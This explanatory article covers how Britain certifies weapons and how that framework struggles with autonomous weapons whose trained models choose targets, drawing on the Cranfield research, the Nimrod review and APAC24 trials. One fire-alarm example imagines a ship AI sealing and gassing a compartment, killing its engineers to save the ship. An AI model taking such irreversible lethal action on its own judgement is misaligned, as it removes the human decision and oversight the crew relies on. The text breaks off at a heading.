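# Certifying autonomous weapons as safe when an AI decides to fire

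## The two certificates behind a conventional weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Armed forces do not normally field any weapon until someone in authority has declared it safe enough to use. In Britain that declaration has two parts, one for the equipment and one for the people who operate it. This arrangement was developed for guns, ships and aircraft whose operators decide when to fire, and it becomes difficult to apply when software inside the weapon makes that decision.

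*Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) uses a handgun to introduce research that Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, carried out at Cranfield University. The gun has design, calibration and maintenance certificates, which show that it is safe to operate. The soldier has training, which qualifies a person to make "predictable judgement calls on how and when to pull the trigger". The armourer who signs for the gun has checked that it fires when someone pulls the trigger and does not fire when someone drops it. Whether a target is a combatant concerns the instructor who passes the soldier, not the armourer, and the instructor in turn knows little about the metallurgy of the barrel. Together they cover a fault in the gun and a mistake by its user, the two ways a handgun can hurt the wrong person.

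### The safety case

A declaration of this kind is supported by a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the handgun, one claim might be that it will not fire if a soldier drops it on concrete. The argument is that an internal block keeps the firing pin off the cartridge until the trigger moves, and the evidence is a series of drop tests on guns from the production line. The case applies only to the stated setting, so if the guns were tested only down to minus ten degrees, it does not cover an exercise in the Arctic.

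The current British rules on equipment are in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), a chapter of the ministry's safety manual. Either the official who runs the procurement programme or the eventual user owns the safety case, and someone independent assures it. The user reviews it at least every two years, and it has to change whenever the equipment, its use or the understanding of its risks changes materially. A commanding officer who wants to use equipment outside the limits of its safety case should hold a written dispensation from higher in the chain of command. The manual uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice, and much of its guidance on safety cases uses "should". Unless law or regulation settles the matter, the head of the programme can decide whether the equipment needs a safety case at all.

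Spayne, Lacey and colleagues describe in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* how the Royal Navy divides the work between two sets of organisations. Equipment and platform authorities are responsible for "safe to operate", meaning that the equipment is designed, built and maintained so that people can use it safely. They defend the safety case and obtain certification from the Naval Authority, which turns civil maritime regulations into naval rules and approves special policy where no civil rule exists, as with weapons. "Operate safely" is the declaration that the people using the equipment have the training, competence and organisation to do so safely. Training authorities prepare those people, and the commanding officer of the ship or unit makes sure they follow their training and the law.

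Ships are under firmer rules than equipment in general. Under regulations listed in the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA02 DMR Compliance Matrix for 2026 Edition*, an Accountable Person "shall" demonstrate the ship's safety case and set the limits within which it can operate safely, and activity outside those limits is allowed only by exception. DE&S's *SEP Leaflet 17 2023* (2025), guidance from the ministry's procurement arm, defines the Accountable Person as the individual accountable for "Operate Safely". The same role has half a dozen other titles in other regulations. The split also appears in Australia, where the Department of Defence's *Introduction to the Defence Seaworthiness Program* (2026) states the aim that naval vessels be "safe to operate and operated safely".

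Spayne and colleagues compare the equipment certificate to the MOT, the British roadworthiness test for vehicles, and the operators' training to the driving licence. The MOT inspector checks things like brakes and tyres but does not assess the driver. The driving examiner watches the driver for well under an hour on a few local roads, then grants a licence that also covers motorways, fog and foreign cities. This is a large inference from a small sample, and society accepts it because examiners have long experience of how people who pass the test go on to drive. An "operate safely" declaration depends on the same sort of inference about soldiers and sailors.

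### Nimrod and the duty holders

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In a lecture to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the cause was leaking fuel that met a hot pipe.

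The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave called it "paper safety". The ministry had outsourced it to the original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. None of the operators or engineers at the aircraft's home base took part, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session when 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly mitigated.

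Haddon-Cave took one remedy from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York. They held that no system is absolutely safe, so a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe". Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the document a "Risk Case" for this reason. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* includes the ministry's reply that a new name would only add confusion. The ministry did accept the substance for aircraft, including a definition of the safety case as reasonable confirmation that risks are properly managed. The York wording is the better model for an autonomous weapon's certificate because it requires the writer to name the risks.

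Haddon-Cave also recommended that the ministry identify three duty holders in each air domain, one at the top, one in the operating authority and one in the unit. A duty holder is the named officer or official who is responsible for a risk to life and decides whether the activity that causes it may go ahead. According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), ministers accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including this one.

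The Ministry of Defence has since extended duty holding from aviation to every part of defence, though not to every activity. Under *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), it applies where regulation requires it, or where an activity carries a credible and foreseeable risk to life and the ordinary legal arrangements for protecting people seem inadequate. Duty holding adds to the employer's legal duty of care, which still applies.

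A duty holder must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) explains this as reducing risk until further measures would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefit". The word "grossly" makes the test favour safety. If a second safety catch on the handgun would cost slightly more than the injuries it prevents, the duty holder should still fit it, and can refuse only when the cost is out of all proportion to the benefit.

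The risk must also be tolerable, which is a separate test. The ministry defines a tolerable risk as one that society is willing to live with for the sake of certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly. This is different from an acceptable risk. A weapon could pass the first test because nobody knows how to make it any safer, and fail the second because it is still too dangerous.

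### How a risk moves up the chain

The chain of duty holders changed on 1 September 2026, when the ministry revised its safety rules to fit Defence Reform, a reorganisation that groups the whole of British defence into four areas. There are now four levels of duty holder. For the Royal Navy they run as follows:

| Level | Who | Part in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery Duty Holder | An officer or official with a letter of appointment | Supervises the activity day to day |
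| Operating Duty Holder | A more senior one, also appointed by letter | Oversees the activity as senior management |
| Senior Duty Holder | Typically the First Sea Lord, as head of the service | Sets how much risk the two lower levels may hold, and can stop the activity |
| Executive Duty Holder | The Chief of the Defence Staff, as head of the Armed Forces area | Appoints the Senior Duty Holder and takes unresolved risks to the Secretary of State |

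The previous rules, in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2024), set out a chain of three levels, with the most senior leader of each defence organisation at the top as Senior Duty Holder. The reform has put the Chief of the Defence Staff between the First Sea Lord and the minister, so documents from before September 2026 describe a chain that no longer exists. The reform did not change the two statements at the bottom of the chain, "safe to operate" and "operate safely".

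A duty holder who cannot make a risk both ALARP and tolerable refers it to the duty holder above, to whom they have direct access. If nobody in the chain can reduce the risk enough, it goes to the Secretary of State, and the Senior Duty Holder can take it there directly when time is short. Meanwhile, the activity should stop unless a minister has already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it.

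That exception exists because armed forces take risks deliberately. Spayne and colleagues describe duty holders as the people who approve departures from civil safety rules for military gain. Commanding officers manage the minor risks and pass the major ones up. In an emergency, a commanding officer may breach the rules without asking permission if the breach is justifiable, and is then accountable for it whatever the risk to life. The 2026 rules similarly recognise that a duty holder may be unable to stop an activity that is critical to an operation.

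The outside organisations that supply equipment, which the ministry calls "duty holder facing", provide the equipment half of the safety argument. They must give the duty holder evidence, in a safety case or equivalent, that the equipment is safe to use, and must report any failure to meet the agreed safety criteria. Manufacturers also have their own legal duties to test what they supply and to warn the user if it becomes unsafe. The duty holder combines this evidence with what the training authorities and commanding officers know about the crew, and is the first person in the process who has to judge the weapon and its users together.

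### Automatic, automated and autonomous

People who work with weapons use these three words loosely. Spayne and colleagues interviewed twenty people from the ministry and industry. Most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones, even though they knew equipment such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, in detail. The Cranfield team uses a series of fire alarms as examples to distinguish the terms.

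In an automatic alarm, smoke reaches a detector and the detector sets off a bell. One change in the surroundings triggers one response.

An automated alarm combines several sensors according to rules an engineer wrote beforehand. Heat without smoke produces a warning to investigate, smoke without heat produces an alarm, and heat and smoke together produce an alarm and turn on the sprays.

The autonomous version is an AI that manages a whole ship. It detects a fire in a machinery space and processes data on the crew's positions, the fuel tanks' condition, the maintenance logs and the enemy's movements. It estimates that the engineers in the compartment can neither put the fire out nor escape before the flames reach a leaking fuel valve. So it seals the compartment with the engineers inside and floods it with gas, which kills them and saves the ship. With slightly different data, it might have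 done something else. A chief engineer might or might not have made the same choice, and might have had to justify the decision in court either way. The software now makes a judgement that the navy used to train a person to make.

The same team regards autonomy as a state that a system can enter and leave. Their interviewees compared it to a volume control. A ship might sail under manual control in the morning and autonomously in the afternoon.

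Governments have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to Parliament, contrasts a broad definition, similar to the one the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted in 2021, with a stricter one the British government has used. The strict definition requires a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Enemark points out that this would seem to cover only highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future, whereas the broad definition covers some weapons already in service. The broad definition is more useful to a certifier, who has to assess the weapon at hand. It depends on whether a human acts after activation, however the software works, so a gun like Phalanx arguably meets it when left to engage missiles by itself, even though it follows only written rules. A weapon in which a trained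 model picks the target is harder to certify.

A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from data. An engineer wrote the rules for the automated fire alarm, and another engineer can read them. To build a model that recognises tanks, developers start with a program containing many adjustable numbers, often millions. They run it on labelled pictures, some with tanks and some without, and a mathematical procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the program's answers match most of the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like. Whatever rule the model follows is spread across those numbers, so an inspector cannot read it the way they could read a line of code.

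The inspector also cannot test every case. Two sensors that each report yes or no have four possible combinations, and an engineer can check them all. A black-and-white picture only 100 dots wide and 100 high has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Developers can freeze the model after training, so that its numbers no longer change and the same picture normally produces the same answer. But in service the camera will almost never take a picture identical to one from the tests, so the inspector cannot look up the model's response in the test results.

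## Why neither certificate covers an AI that decides to fire

An armourer can leave questions about target choice to the soldier's instructor. When a trained model picks the target, the inspector has nobody to leave them to, because no soldier makes the choice.

Spayne and colleagues use this problem to argue for a third certificate, "safe to operate itself safely". They draw "safe to operate" and "operate safely" as separate circles in a Venn diagram. These move closer together as a system becomes more autonomous, and overlap once an AI in the weapon's software controls the decision to fire.

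### How the circles converge

To show how far apart the circles are at each stage, Spayne and colleagues use a scale with seven settings:

| Setting | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M | Manual | A person operates the system directly |
| R | Remote control | A person operates it from somewhere else |
| 1 | Assisted | Simple automation helps the operator, as cruise control helps a driver |
| 2 | Partial | The system responds to more complex inputs, as when adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep its distance from the car ahead |
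| 3 | Conditional | The system works independently in a defined environment, like a driverless car on a racetrack, and a person watching can override it |
| 4 | High | The system works independently in a less restricted environment, and people can override it but very rarely do |
| 5 | Full | Nobody can override it |

At the manual end, one set of organisations examines the machine and another examines the people, and they hardly need to talk to each other. At degree 2 the same organisations do the work, but they have to cooperate more closely. A driver with adaptive cruise control needs to know which obstacles the radar misses, so the driving instructor has to learn this from the engineers. At degree 4 the machine does what the driver used to do, so examining the machine overlaps with examining the driver.

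Equipment authorities normally certify software by its integrity level. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more evidence they require that the software meets its specification. The Cranfield team argues that this method does not work for machine learning because a model's decisions are unpredictable. Here, "unpredictable" means that nobody can work out a model's answer to a new picture without running it, not that a frozen model behaves at random. There is therefore no specification of the model's behaviour to check it against.

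Training authorities know a great deal about developing judgement, but only in people, through courses, exercises and examinations. An AI model is trained on data, and it takes a data scientist to judge whether the data are good enough. The Navy set up its training authorities to teach sailors, and they do not have that expertise.

The AI is part of the equipment and does the operator's job, so both organisations have a reason to be interested in its conduct, but neither has the skills to assess it. This is why the overlap between the two circles is a gap. The existing certificates are still necessary, because the weapon has a barrel, a motor and a good deal of ordinary software, and the people who maintain it or step in during an emergency still need training.

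Autonomy is a state that a system can enter and leave, so the certificates can cover the same ship at some times and not at others. The Cranfield team imagines a small warship that sails with a crew on most days. Before a near-suicidal action, the crew leaves and the ship fights by itself, with the oxygen removed from some compartments to prevent fires. The two existing certificates would cover the ship the day before the action but not during it.

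The top of the scale fits weapons badly. The team describes a degree 5 system as one that never needs human intervention, and wrote in 2024 that no such system was yet possible. But a munition can lack an override just because it has flown out of radio range. Watts reports in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which a House of Lords inquiry received in 2023, that a United Nations panel suggested Kargu-2 munitions in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The manufacturer disputes this. The scale combines how much a weapon decides for itself with whether anyone can stop it, so a certifier should record the two separately.

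### What the two certificates take for granted

Driverless cars had already raised the same problem. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that a driverless car would need to be "licensed" as both a vehicle and a driver, and that the two kinds of approval have quite different foundations.

Regulators approve vehicles by setting performance standards for well-defined conditions. A braking standard, for example, might set a maximum stopping distance for a given speed and road surface. Engineers can write such a standard because a driver handles everything it leaves out. Even with adaptive cruise control, the driver has to decide whether the road and traffic are suitable before switching it on, and has to keep checking afterwards. An autonomous car takes over the driver's job of recognising the situation. London and Danks conclude that regulators then lack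 the fixed conditions they need to write any performance standard, and they doubt that a standard for recognising situations is possible.

A weapons standard might require the model to identify a certain type of tank at two kilometres in daylight, with no more than a given number of mistakes. A team could test that, but the tank might be a wreck or a museum exhibit, or its crew might be surrendering. A gun's specification never had to cover these cases because the soldier holding the gun would notice them.

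London and Danks observe that the driving test rests on the assumption that human abilities shown on a simple course will carry over to other roads. Military training also assumes that human abilities will carry over to new situations. Recruits arrive with at least sixteen years' experience of other people. They can tell a child from an adult and a frightened person from an aggressive one, and they know that a man carrying a spade is probably going to dig. Instructors add weapon drills and the law of war, without testing whether recruits can recognise a child in a raincoat.

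A model lacks the background that a recruit brings to the examination. It may reach the right answers in a way that works only on the examination's pictures, so a pass is much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere than a recruit's pass would be. Certifiers therefore cannot just put the weapon through the soldier's course.

A soldier who kills unlawfully may also go to prison, and knows this when deciding whether to fire. How much this restrains anyone in a firefight is hard to measure, but commanding officers rely partly on military discipline when they vouch for a crew. Spayne and colleagues say it is hard to get the risk from an autonomous system as low as reasonably practicable when nothing like human accountability applies to it. The navy can withdraw a model that has fired wrongly, which protects the next potential victim, but the prospect of withdrawal has no effect on what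 a frozen model does. The law has a similar split, with one set of rules for weapons and another for fighters, and Hughes, Sweeney and Fijalkowski (2020) say in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* that autonomous weapons act as both.

### The certification of APAC24

The Royal Navy has some practical experience of how the division of responsibility breaks down. APAC24 is a standard Pacific 24 boat that NavyX, the Navy's unit for testing new technology, fitted with an autonomy package. Early in October 2023 the Naval Authority certified it to operate at degree 3, within limited areas and only for experiments. It was one of the first boats certified to that degree. *Certifying for Operate Safely* describes what happened. Baker and Balfour, who wrote the paper, are naval architects, one at NavyX and the other at the ministry's procurement arm, and they had to get the boat certified.

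The degree comes from the scale used by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Degree 3 means a remotely controlled ship with nobody on board, and degree 4 means a ship that makes its own decisions. The Cranfield team would place pure remote control at R, below even cruise control, and they criticise the IMO scale for mostly describing kinds of remote control. What "degree 3" or "degree 4" means for a naval vessel therefore depends on whose scale the writer is using.

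Most of the trouble with APAC24 concerned the risk to other people at sea. When the boat had a crew, the hazard log, which lists what could cause harm and how to control it, concentrated on the people aboard, and the risk to outsiders received little scrutiny. With nobody aboard, a collision could injure only outsiders. While APAC24 operated at degrees 1 and 2, the operating organisation was responsible for this risk as part of "operate safely". At degree 3, the assessors asked the platform authority, which is responsible for the equipment, to argue that the risk was under control.

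The platform authority could supply an emergency stop that shut off the boat's automation on command or when the radio link failed, and show that the stop was reliable. But it could not make sure that nobody else was in the water, because that depended on operators choosing a suitable area, keeping it clear and knowing when to press the stop. Baker and Balfour note that the operating side already handles the comparable risk to "uninvolved persons" for remotely piloted aircraft.

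The usual ways of producing evidence did not help much either. Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and classifies ships, offered a certificate for unmanned systems, but it mainly covered basic functions such as whether the boat started and stopped on command. It did not cover how long the boat took to stop or how far away it could identify an object, so many naval certifiers would not accept it as significant evidence. The Navy also normally sends a ship and its crew to Flag Officer Sea Training, an organisation that runs exercises to see whether they can work safely. Baker and Balfour ask how this could be done without a crew.

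The regulators watched APAC24 in action. NavyX's trial plan set out each manoeuvre and what would count as success, but the regulators had no specific criteria for deciding whether the boat was safe to operate, or whether anyone could operate it safely. Without such criteria, people can still disagree about a boat's safety even if it performs well in a trial.

Baker and Balfour would keep responsibility divided between the platform authority and the operating organisation, but would expand the platform authority's share. It would also have to show that the autonomous system behaves predictably when nobody is directly controlling it, and that operators have what they need to supervise it. The operating organisation would remain responsible for the risk to everyone, including outsiders. Baker and Balfour also suspect that certifiers hold autonomous boats to a harsher standard than crewed ones.

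The case only partly supports the Cranfield diagnosis. It shows that responsibility became unclear in practice as soon as the crew left the boat, before any software was making decisions of much consequence. It provides little evidence about whether anyone can assess learned judgement, because the hazard in dispute was an ordinary collision.

### Steering and firing

The Naval Authority has since certified more than fifty boats to degree 3, according to its deputy head, Bain (2025), in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*. Bain describes three routes to degree 4. Under the first, a vessel may run autonomously if it stays in a cleared range, with no outsiders within three nautical miles, or keeps to a predicted passing distance from other traffic. An operator must be able to take over if these conditions fail. Under the second, a vessel may run autonomously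 among others if it can detect objects at least as far away as a human at the helm could. For the third, an independent assessor tests in simulation whether the vessel follows the international regulations for preventing collisions.

The people watching APAC24 did not have pass criteria like these. The criteria also weaken London and Danks's doubts, at least for ships, since the Authority has found a way to set standards for a machine that must deal with changing traffic. It had the advantage that seafarers already had written rules for avoiding collisions and that anyone can measure the distance between two vessels. No comparable measurement shows whether a person on a quayside is a fighter or a dock worker.

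Bain treats control of the firing chain as a separate matter, in which the law of armed conflict limits how much autonomy is possible. So a certificate for autonomous navigation gives no reason to think the same vessel could safely choose its own targets. The distinction matters more as navies put both functions on one ship. Dee (2026) reported in *Royal Navy trials ship XV Patrick Blackett conducts Nyan OWE launch* that the Navy's experimental ship had carried out degree four autonomy trials and launched a one-way effector, a kind of expendable attack drone.

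British regulators accept that part of the problem is new. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls the rules for autopilots mature, but places a vessel that plans and carries out its own manoeuvres outside "the existing regulatory framework". The guide still requires evidence under both of the old headings. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Navy* (2025), a minister promised options for more flexible regulation by April 2026.

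### The objection from Phalanx

The Phalanx gun appears to be a counterexample to the argument that the next weapon that fires by itself should need a third certificate. Royal Navy ships and auxiliaries have carried it for many years under the two existing certificates. Watts notes that it can reportedly track six targets at once, and that in automatic mode it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision.

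Engineers wrote the criteria by which Phalanx classifies something as a threat, such as its speed and course, and other engineers can read and test them. The crew supplies the rest of the judgement by deciding when to put the gun into automatic mode, which they should do only when they know that friendly aircraft are out of the way. The equipment certificate covers the gun's response and the crew's training covers the decision to allow it, so together they leave very little uncovered.

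That answer assumes the crew understands the gun. Watts reports that operators of air defence systems have sometimes lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing targets, as their role changed from controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. A crew in that position cannot really supply the judgement that "operate safely" is supposed to guarantee, even though every rule in the software is written down. The long service of such guns shows that authorities were willing to certify them, but it is weaker evidence that the certificates covered everything they should have.

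Suppose the Navy replaced Phalanx's written criteria with a trained model that sorted approaching objects into missiles and aircraft. An engineer could no longer read why the gun had not fired on one airliner, or be confident that it would not fire on the next. The crew could still reduce the danger by using automatic mode only far from civil air routes. How far a weapon falls into the gap left by the two certificates therefore depends on how much of the decision comes from a trained model and how much the people who activate the weapon can control its surroundings, so even a weapon that fires by itself may be largely outside the gap.

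*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that nobody can assess a weapon's reliability without considering who uses it and where, and that the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. This is a good reason for the duty holder to keep judging the weapon and its users together, but it does not close the gap, because someone must still examine the model.

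### Is this only software safety?

Engineers have another reason to be sceptical. They have certified safety-critical software for decades, and learned software might only need better versions of the methods they already use. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) makes a detailed case for extending those methods. Groom, a retired commodore, was previously the Defence Maritime Regulator.

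The starting point is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, supplemented by TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class 1, existing standards are enough, as with a system that follows written rules. In Class 2, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. In Class 3, which would include an opaque controller that operates by itself in an open environment and keeps learning while in use, no such methods are known.

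The worked example is a boat that uses a camera and a trained model to avoid collisions. The model does not learn in service and a radar checks it, so it falls into Class 2. Since nobody can write down what every ship looks like, the specification describes the data instead. It states how many images the developers need, which objects, weather and locations the images must include, how people should label them, and how independent reviewers should check the labels.

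Cranfield University's project page, *Safe to operate itself safely*, says of the overlap that "In this space no policy exists". Barker and colleagues point to JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI, which has set general requirements for safety and governance since 2024. This is a serious answer to the problem of the missing specification, and it shows that the gap is smaller than the Cranfield researchers suggest. Barker and colleagues agree that detailed methods for individual AI components remain underdeveloped.

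They also concede that the old methods either assume software that behaves in a fixed, repeatable way or depend heavily on human operators to reduce risk. Neither condition holds for an AI that decides to fire. They advise against using Class 3 technology by itself in any safety function, and say developers should bring it down a class by restricting where it operates, having simpler systems check its decisions, or giving it a safe state to fall back on.

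Some of this works well for weapons. A weapon has an obvious safe state, which is not to fire, although something has to detect in time that the decision is in doubt. Checking the decision itself is harder. On the boat, the camera and the radar both help to detect whether something is ahead. A second sensor on a weapon can likewise help to confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but radar can't show whether the people beside the tank are surrendering. For judgements like that, the redundancy that put the boat's model in Class 2 may not exist.

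The software objection therefore holds for much of what a targeting model does, particularly recognizing distinctive military objects, but not for decisions that depend on what people are doing or intend to do. It also leaves open the institutional question of who is qualified to judge whether a model's choices are good enough to replace a soldier's. A standard can specify what evidence a supplier should collect about the model without settling that question.

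### Does a given weapon fall in the gap?

A certifier can find out by asking the following questions about each of the weapon's modes.

1. Who chooses what the weapon fires at once someone has activated it? If a person approves each shot, and has the time and information to refuse, that person's training still covers the choice.

2. Does a trained model influence the choice? The Lords committee quoted in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* noted that autonomy can be present in some critical functions and not others, so the certifier should ask separately about detecting, identifying and selecting targets. A model that only steers the weapon does not raise the problem. A model that decides which objects an operator sees might.

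3. Could an engineer write down the right choice in advance for every situation within the operating limits? This may be possible for a known type of enemy radar, and it is not possible for people in a town.

4. Who makes sure that the surroundings suit the weapon while it is active? If a crew can keep everyone else away, as on a cleared range, its training still does much of the work. The answer can change without any change to the weapon. London and Danks would require a new approval for a delivery truck that moved from a few fixed routes to any address in a city, even with identical hardware and software.

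5. Which organisation has judged the model's choices, and did it set the pass mark before the trials? A certifier who gets one name from the equipment side and another from the operators has the same problem as the people who certified APAC24.

A weapon is in the gap if it picks its own targets, a trained model influences the choice, and no competent organisation has judged the model against a pass mark. How much this matters depends on the target and the surroundings. A munition that follows written rules to find one type of radar over open sea may need little more than the existing certificates. If the same munition carries a camera and a trained model and searches a town for armed men, neither certificate covers its most important decision, which is whom to attack.

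## Proposed methods for certifying a weapon's own conduct

There are three main proposals for judging the choices of a munition that searches a town for armed men. A team at Cranfield University would add a third certificate to the two that British weapons already need. Researchers in the United States would license the weapon much as a state licenses a driver, starting with easy conditions. A former fighter pilot would let the weapon choose targets only after it had proved better at this than people are.

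### Safe to operate itself safely

The Cranfield certificate would cover a system's conduct while it is in an autonomous state. Spayne and colleagues compare a sailor, who reacts to new information according to training, experience and judgement, with an autonomous system, which reacts according to its programming and what it has met in its surroundings. Nobody can guarantee how either will respond to an entirely new situation, so the team considers full assurance unattainable. They propose that certifiers instead check the training data, monitor what the system does in use, and let repeated good performance build trust.

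The framework has eight layers. The complete platform is at zero, its contents have negative numbers, and everything around it has positive ones.

| Layer | Subject | What certifiers examine |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | Computation | Each process that turns inputs into outputs, where reasonably practicable |
| -1 | Architecture | How the hardware and software fit together, with established methods for the conventional parts |
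| 0 | Platform | The system's boundaries, its conventional risks, and what its operators need to do |
| 1 | System of systems | The other machines and people it may interact with, whether or not anyone intended it |
| 2 | Operating environment | The place where it will work and the live data available there |
| 2a | Data | The training data, data from third parties, the tools for curating them, and any simulated training environment |
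| 3 | Deployment | Live monitoring, and analysis of the results |
| 4 | Real-world impact | Social, political and economic effects on the communities nearby |

For an armed patrol boat that guards a naval harbour by itself, an ordinary safety case would deal mostly with the boat's own hardware and software. The outer layers add the ferries and fishing boats it will meet, the fog and glare its cameras must work in, and the effect on the town if fear of the boat keeps fishermen ashore.

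Certifiers go through the layers at six steps in the system's life:

1. Prepare. Before buying anything, the organisation settles its main requirements, its terminology and who will govern the system.
2. Cartography. It maps the requirements of the whole system of systems in the intended environment.
3. Global risk assessment. It assesses known and predicted risks, including how easily an operator could take control when the system changes from one state to another. The team suggests using a generative language model to work through the huge number of possible scenarios.
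4. Go/no-go. It decides whether to continue.
5. In-service monitoring. Despite the name, this also covers development and the training of the model.
6. Disposal. It plans how to scrap the system or withdraw it in an emergency. Its data, once cleaned for security, help to train the next generation.

Every layer needs attention at every step, which makes 48 combinations. If the boat's navigation and gun both work autonomously, each may need its own assurance. The team accepts that this is expensive, and that the cost of assurance has stopped earlier projects from getting past the concept stage.

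The go/no-go questions cover the project's cost and feasibility, and which parts of the system need to be autonomous. For the patrol boat, the navy might find that steering has to be autonomous because nobody can steer forty boats at once, while an operator ashore has plenty of time to approve each shot. The gun would then not need the third certificate. This is probably the most useful step in the framework, because it can remove the hardest problem before anyone spends money on it. But the team's 2024 conference paper sets no cost or level of risk at which the answer must be no, so an enthusiastic programme office could approve its own project too easily.

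### Assuring every computation

At the innermost layer, certifiers have to assure all the computations "where reasonably practicable". Spayne and colleagues note that a complex system typically contains billions of them. For conventional software, the job is large but well defined. An engineer can check the distance the boat calculates from a radar echo because there is a correct answer to compare it with.

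The individual computations in a trained model are mostly multiplications and additions. An engineer could verify every one of them and still not know whether the model can tell a fishing boat from an attacker. When the model confuses the two, the arithmetic is usually correct, and an inspector normally has no single wrong number to find.

It is therefore not feasible to assure every computation in a trained model in a way that would help a certifier, so the layer depends heavily on the qualifier "where reasonably practicable". The layer is still useful as an inventory. A certifier can list the processes and note which ones an engineer wrote and which ones a model learned, to see where established methods apply.

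Certifiers may do better to start with the platform and work inwards. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has published advice to consider the whole system that contains an AI before focusing the hazard analysis on the AI itself. On the patrol boat, the same wrong answer from the model might sound a horn or fire a gun, and the certifier can only tell which by checking what the model is connected to.

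### Earning full accreditation

The Cranfield framework would give a newly deployed system only interim accreditation, for a specific environment. Monitoring results would go back to the mapping step so that developers could improve the system. After extensive use with consistently safe results, the system would earn full accreditation, which the authorities could withdraw at any time.

This seems reasonable for navigation, since a boat may cross the same harbour thousands of times and people will usually notice if it hits something. A weapon provides much poorer evidence because it may go years without firing. When it does fire, its own side may be unable to reach the place, and nobody may find out who was in the truck it hit. If the navy counts only the mistakes it hears about, the record of a weapon that fights in remote places will look better than it should.

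Retraining also makes a weapon's service record harder to interpret. Spayne and colleagues want live data to go to the people who curate the training data, so that developers can optimise the system for its surroundings. The retrained model will probably behave much like the old one, so a year of good service by the old one is some evidence about it, but it could have become worse at something the old one did well. The certifier has to decide how much of the record applies to the new model, and the 2024 paper contains no rule for this.

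While a weapon has only interim accreditation, people near it bear the risk that it doesn't work. The duty holder must make that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable from the first day. Interim accreditation should therefore set narrower operating limits, such as a closed range or a single type of target, but require equally strong evidence of safety within them.

### The evidence behind the Cranfield framework

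Cranfield University's *Bridging the assurance gap where human and machine certifications overlap* describes a doctoral project planned to run from June 2022 to June 2026. Spayne surveyed methods from fields including farming, cars and space, and refined the framework using the twenty interviews. Conference presentations led to "fierce debate" and were followed by workshops to test the framework before its final refinement and publication.

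The interviewees knew how the services buy and run equipment, so they could judge whether the framework would fit in. But most had confused automated systems with autonomous ones, which makes them less reliable judges of whether it would catch a dangerous model. Interviews and workshops also cannot show that a weapon that passes is safe. Someone would have to apply the framework to a real system and follow that system in service, as NavyX did with the ordinary certificates and APAC24.

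Spayne has a commercial interest too. A Defence IQ conference biography, *Peter Spayne*, describes him as a former warrant officer and the founder of R2AI, a consultancy that helps organisations adopt AI and autonomy. Still, Spayne and colleagues concluded from their preliminary analysis that some autonomous systems "will never be certified as safe to operate themselves safely". They did not consider it viable, at least in 2024, for the services to buy systems that operate autonomously by default. They would use autonomy mainly in emergencies, such as when an operator is incapacitated.

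They also heard from developers of driverless ships and cars who had assumed nobody would ever need manual controls. Some had left out the controls and even life support, and then had to refit the vehicles or abandon the trials.

The conclusion that some systems must fail is a strength of the framework, because a certificate that every applicant receives is worthless. However, the conference paper does not identify those systems, and a programme manager would want to know which they are before paying for 48 combinations of work.

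### Licensing a machine

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposed that a controlling authority should license an autonomous system for particular missions, in particular environments, under a particular plan for its use. The paper came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. The licence would often cover a team of people and machines. Testers need assurance that any system will faithfully carry out commands, and that an autonomous one will also "dependably command itself".

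A driving licence reflects enough confidence in someone's driving for the purpose, without proving beyond all doubt that they drive well. It also has limits, so a car driver needs another licence for a bus. Tate and colleagues wanted the authority to reach sufficient confidence through a set of "dependability cases", which are like safety cases but can also cover security, reliability or performance.

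Large claims depend on smaller ones. To support the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles, its developers might have to show that it can detect buildings in flight. The claim that a weapon will not fire at ambulances might depend on whether it can recognise one from above when mud covers the red cross. The evidence can be about how the developers built the system or how the finished system behaves. It can include mathematical proofs about the software, test results, the system's history in similar conditions, and the developer's track record.

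### An independent model of correct behaviour

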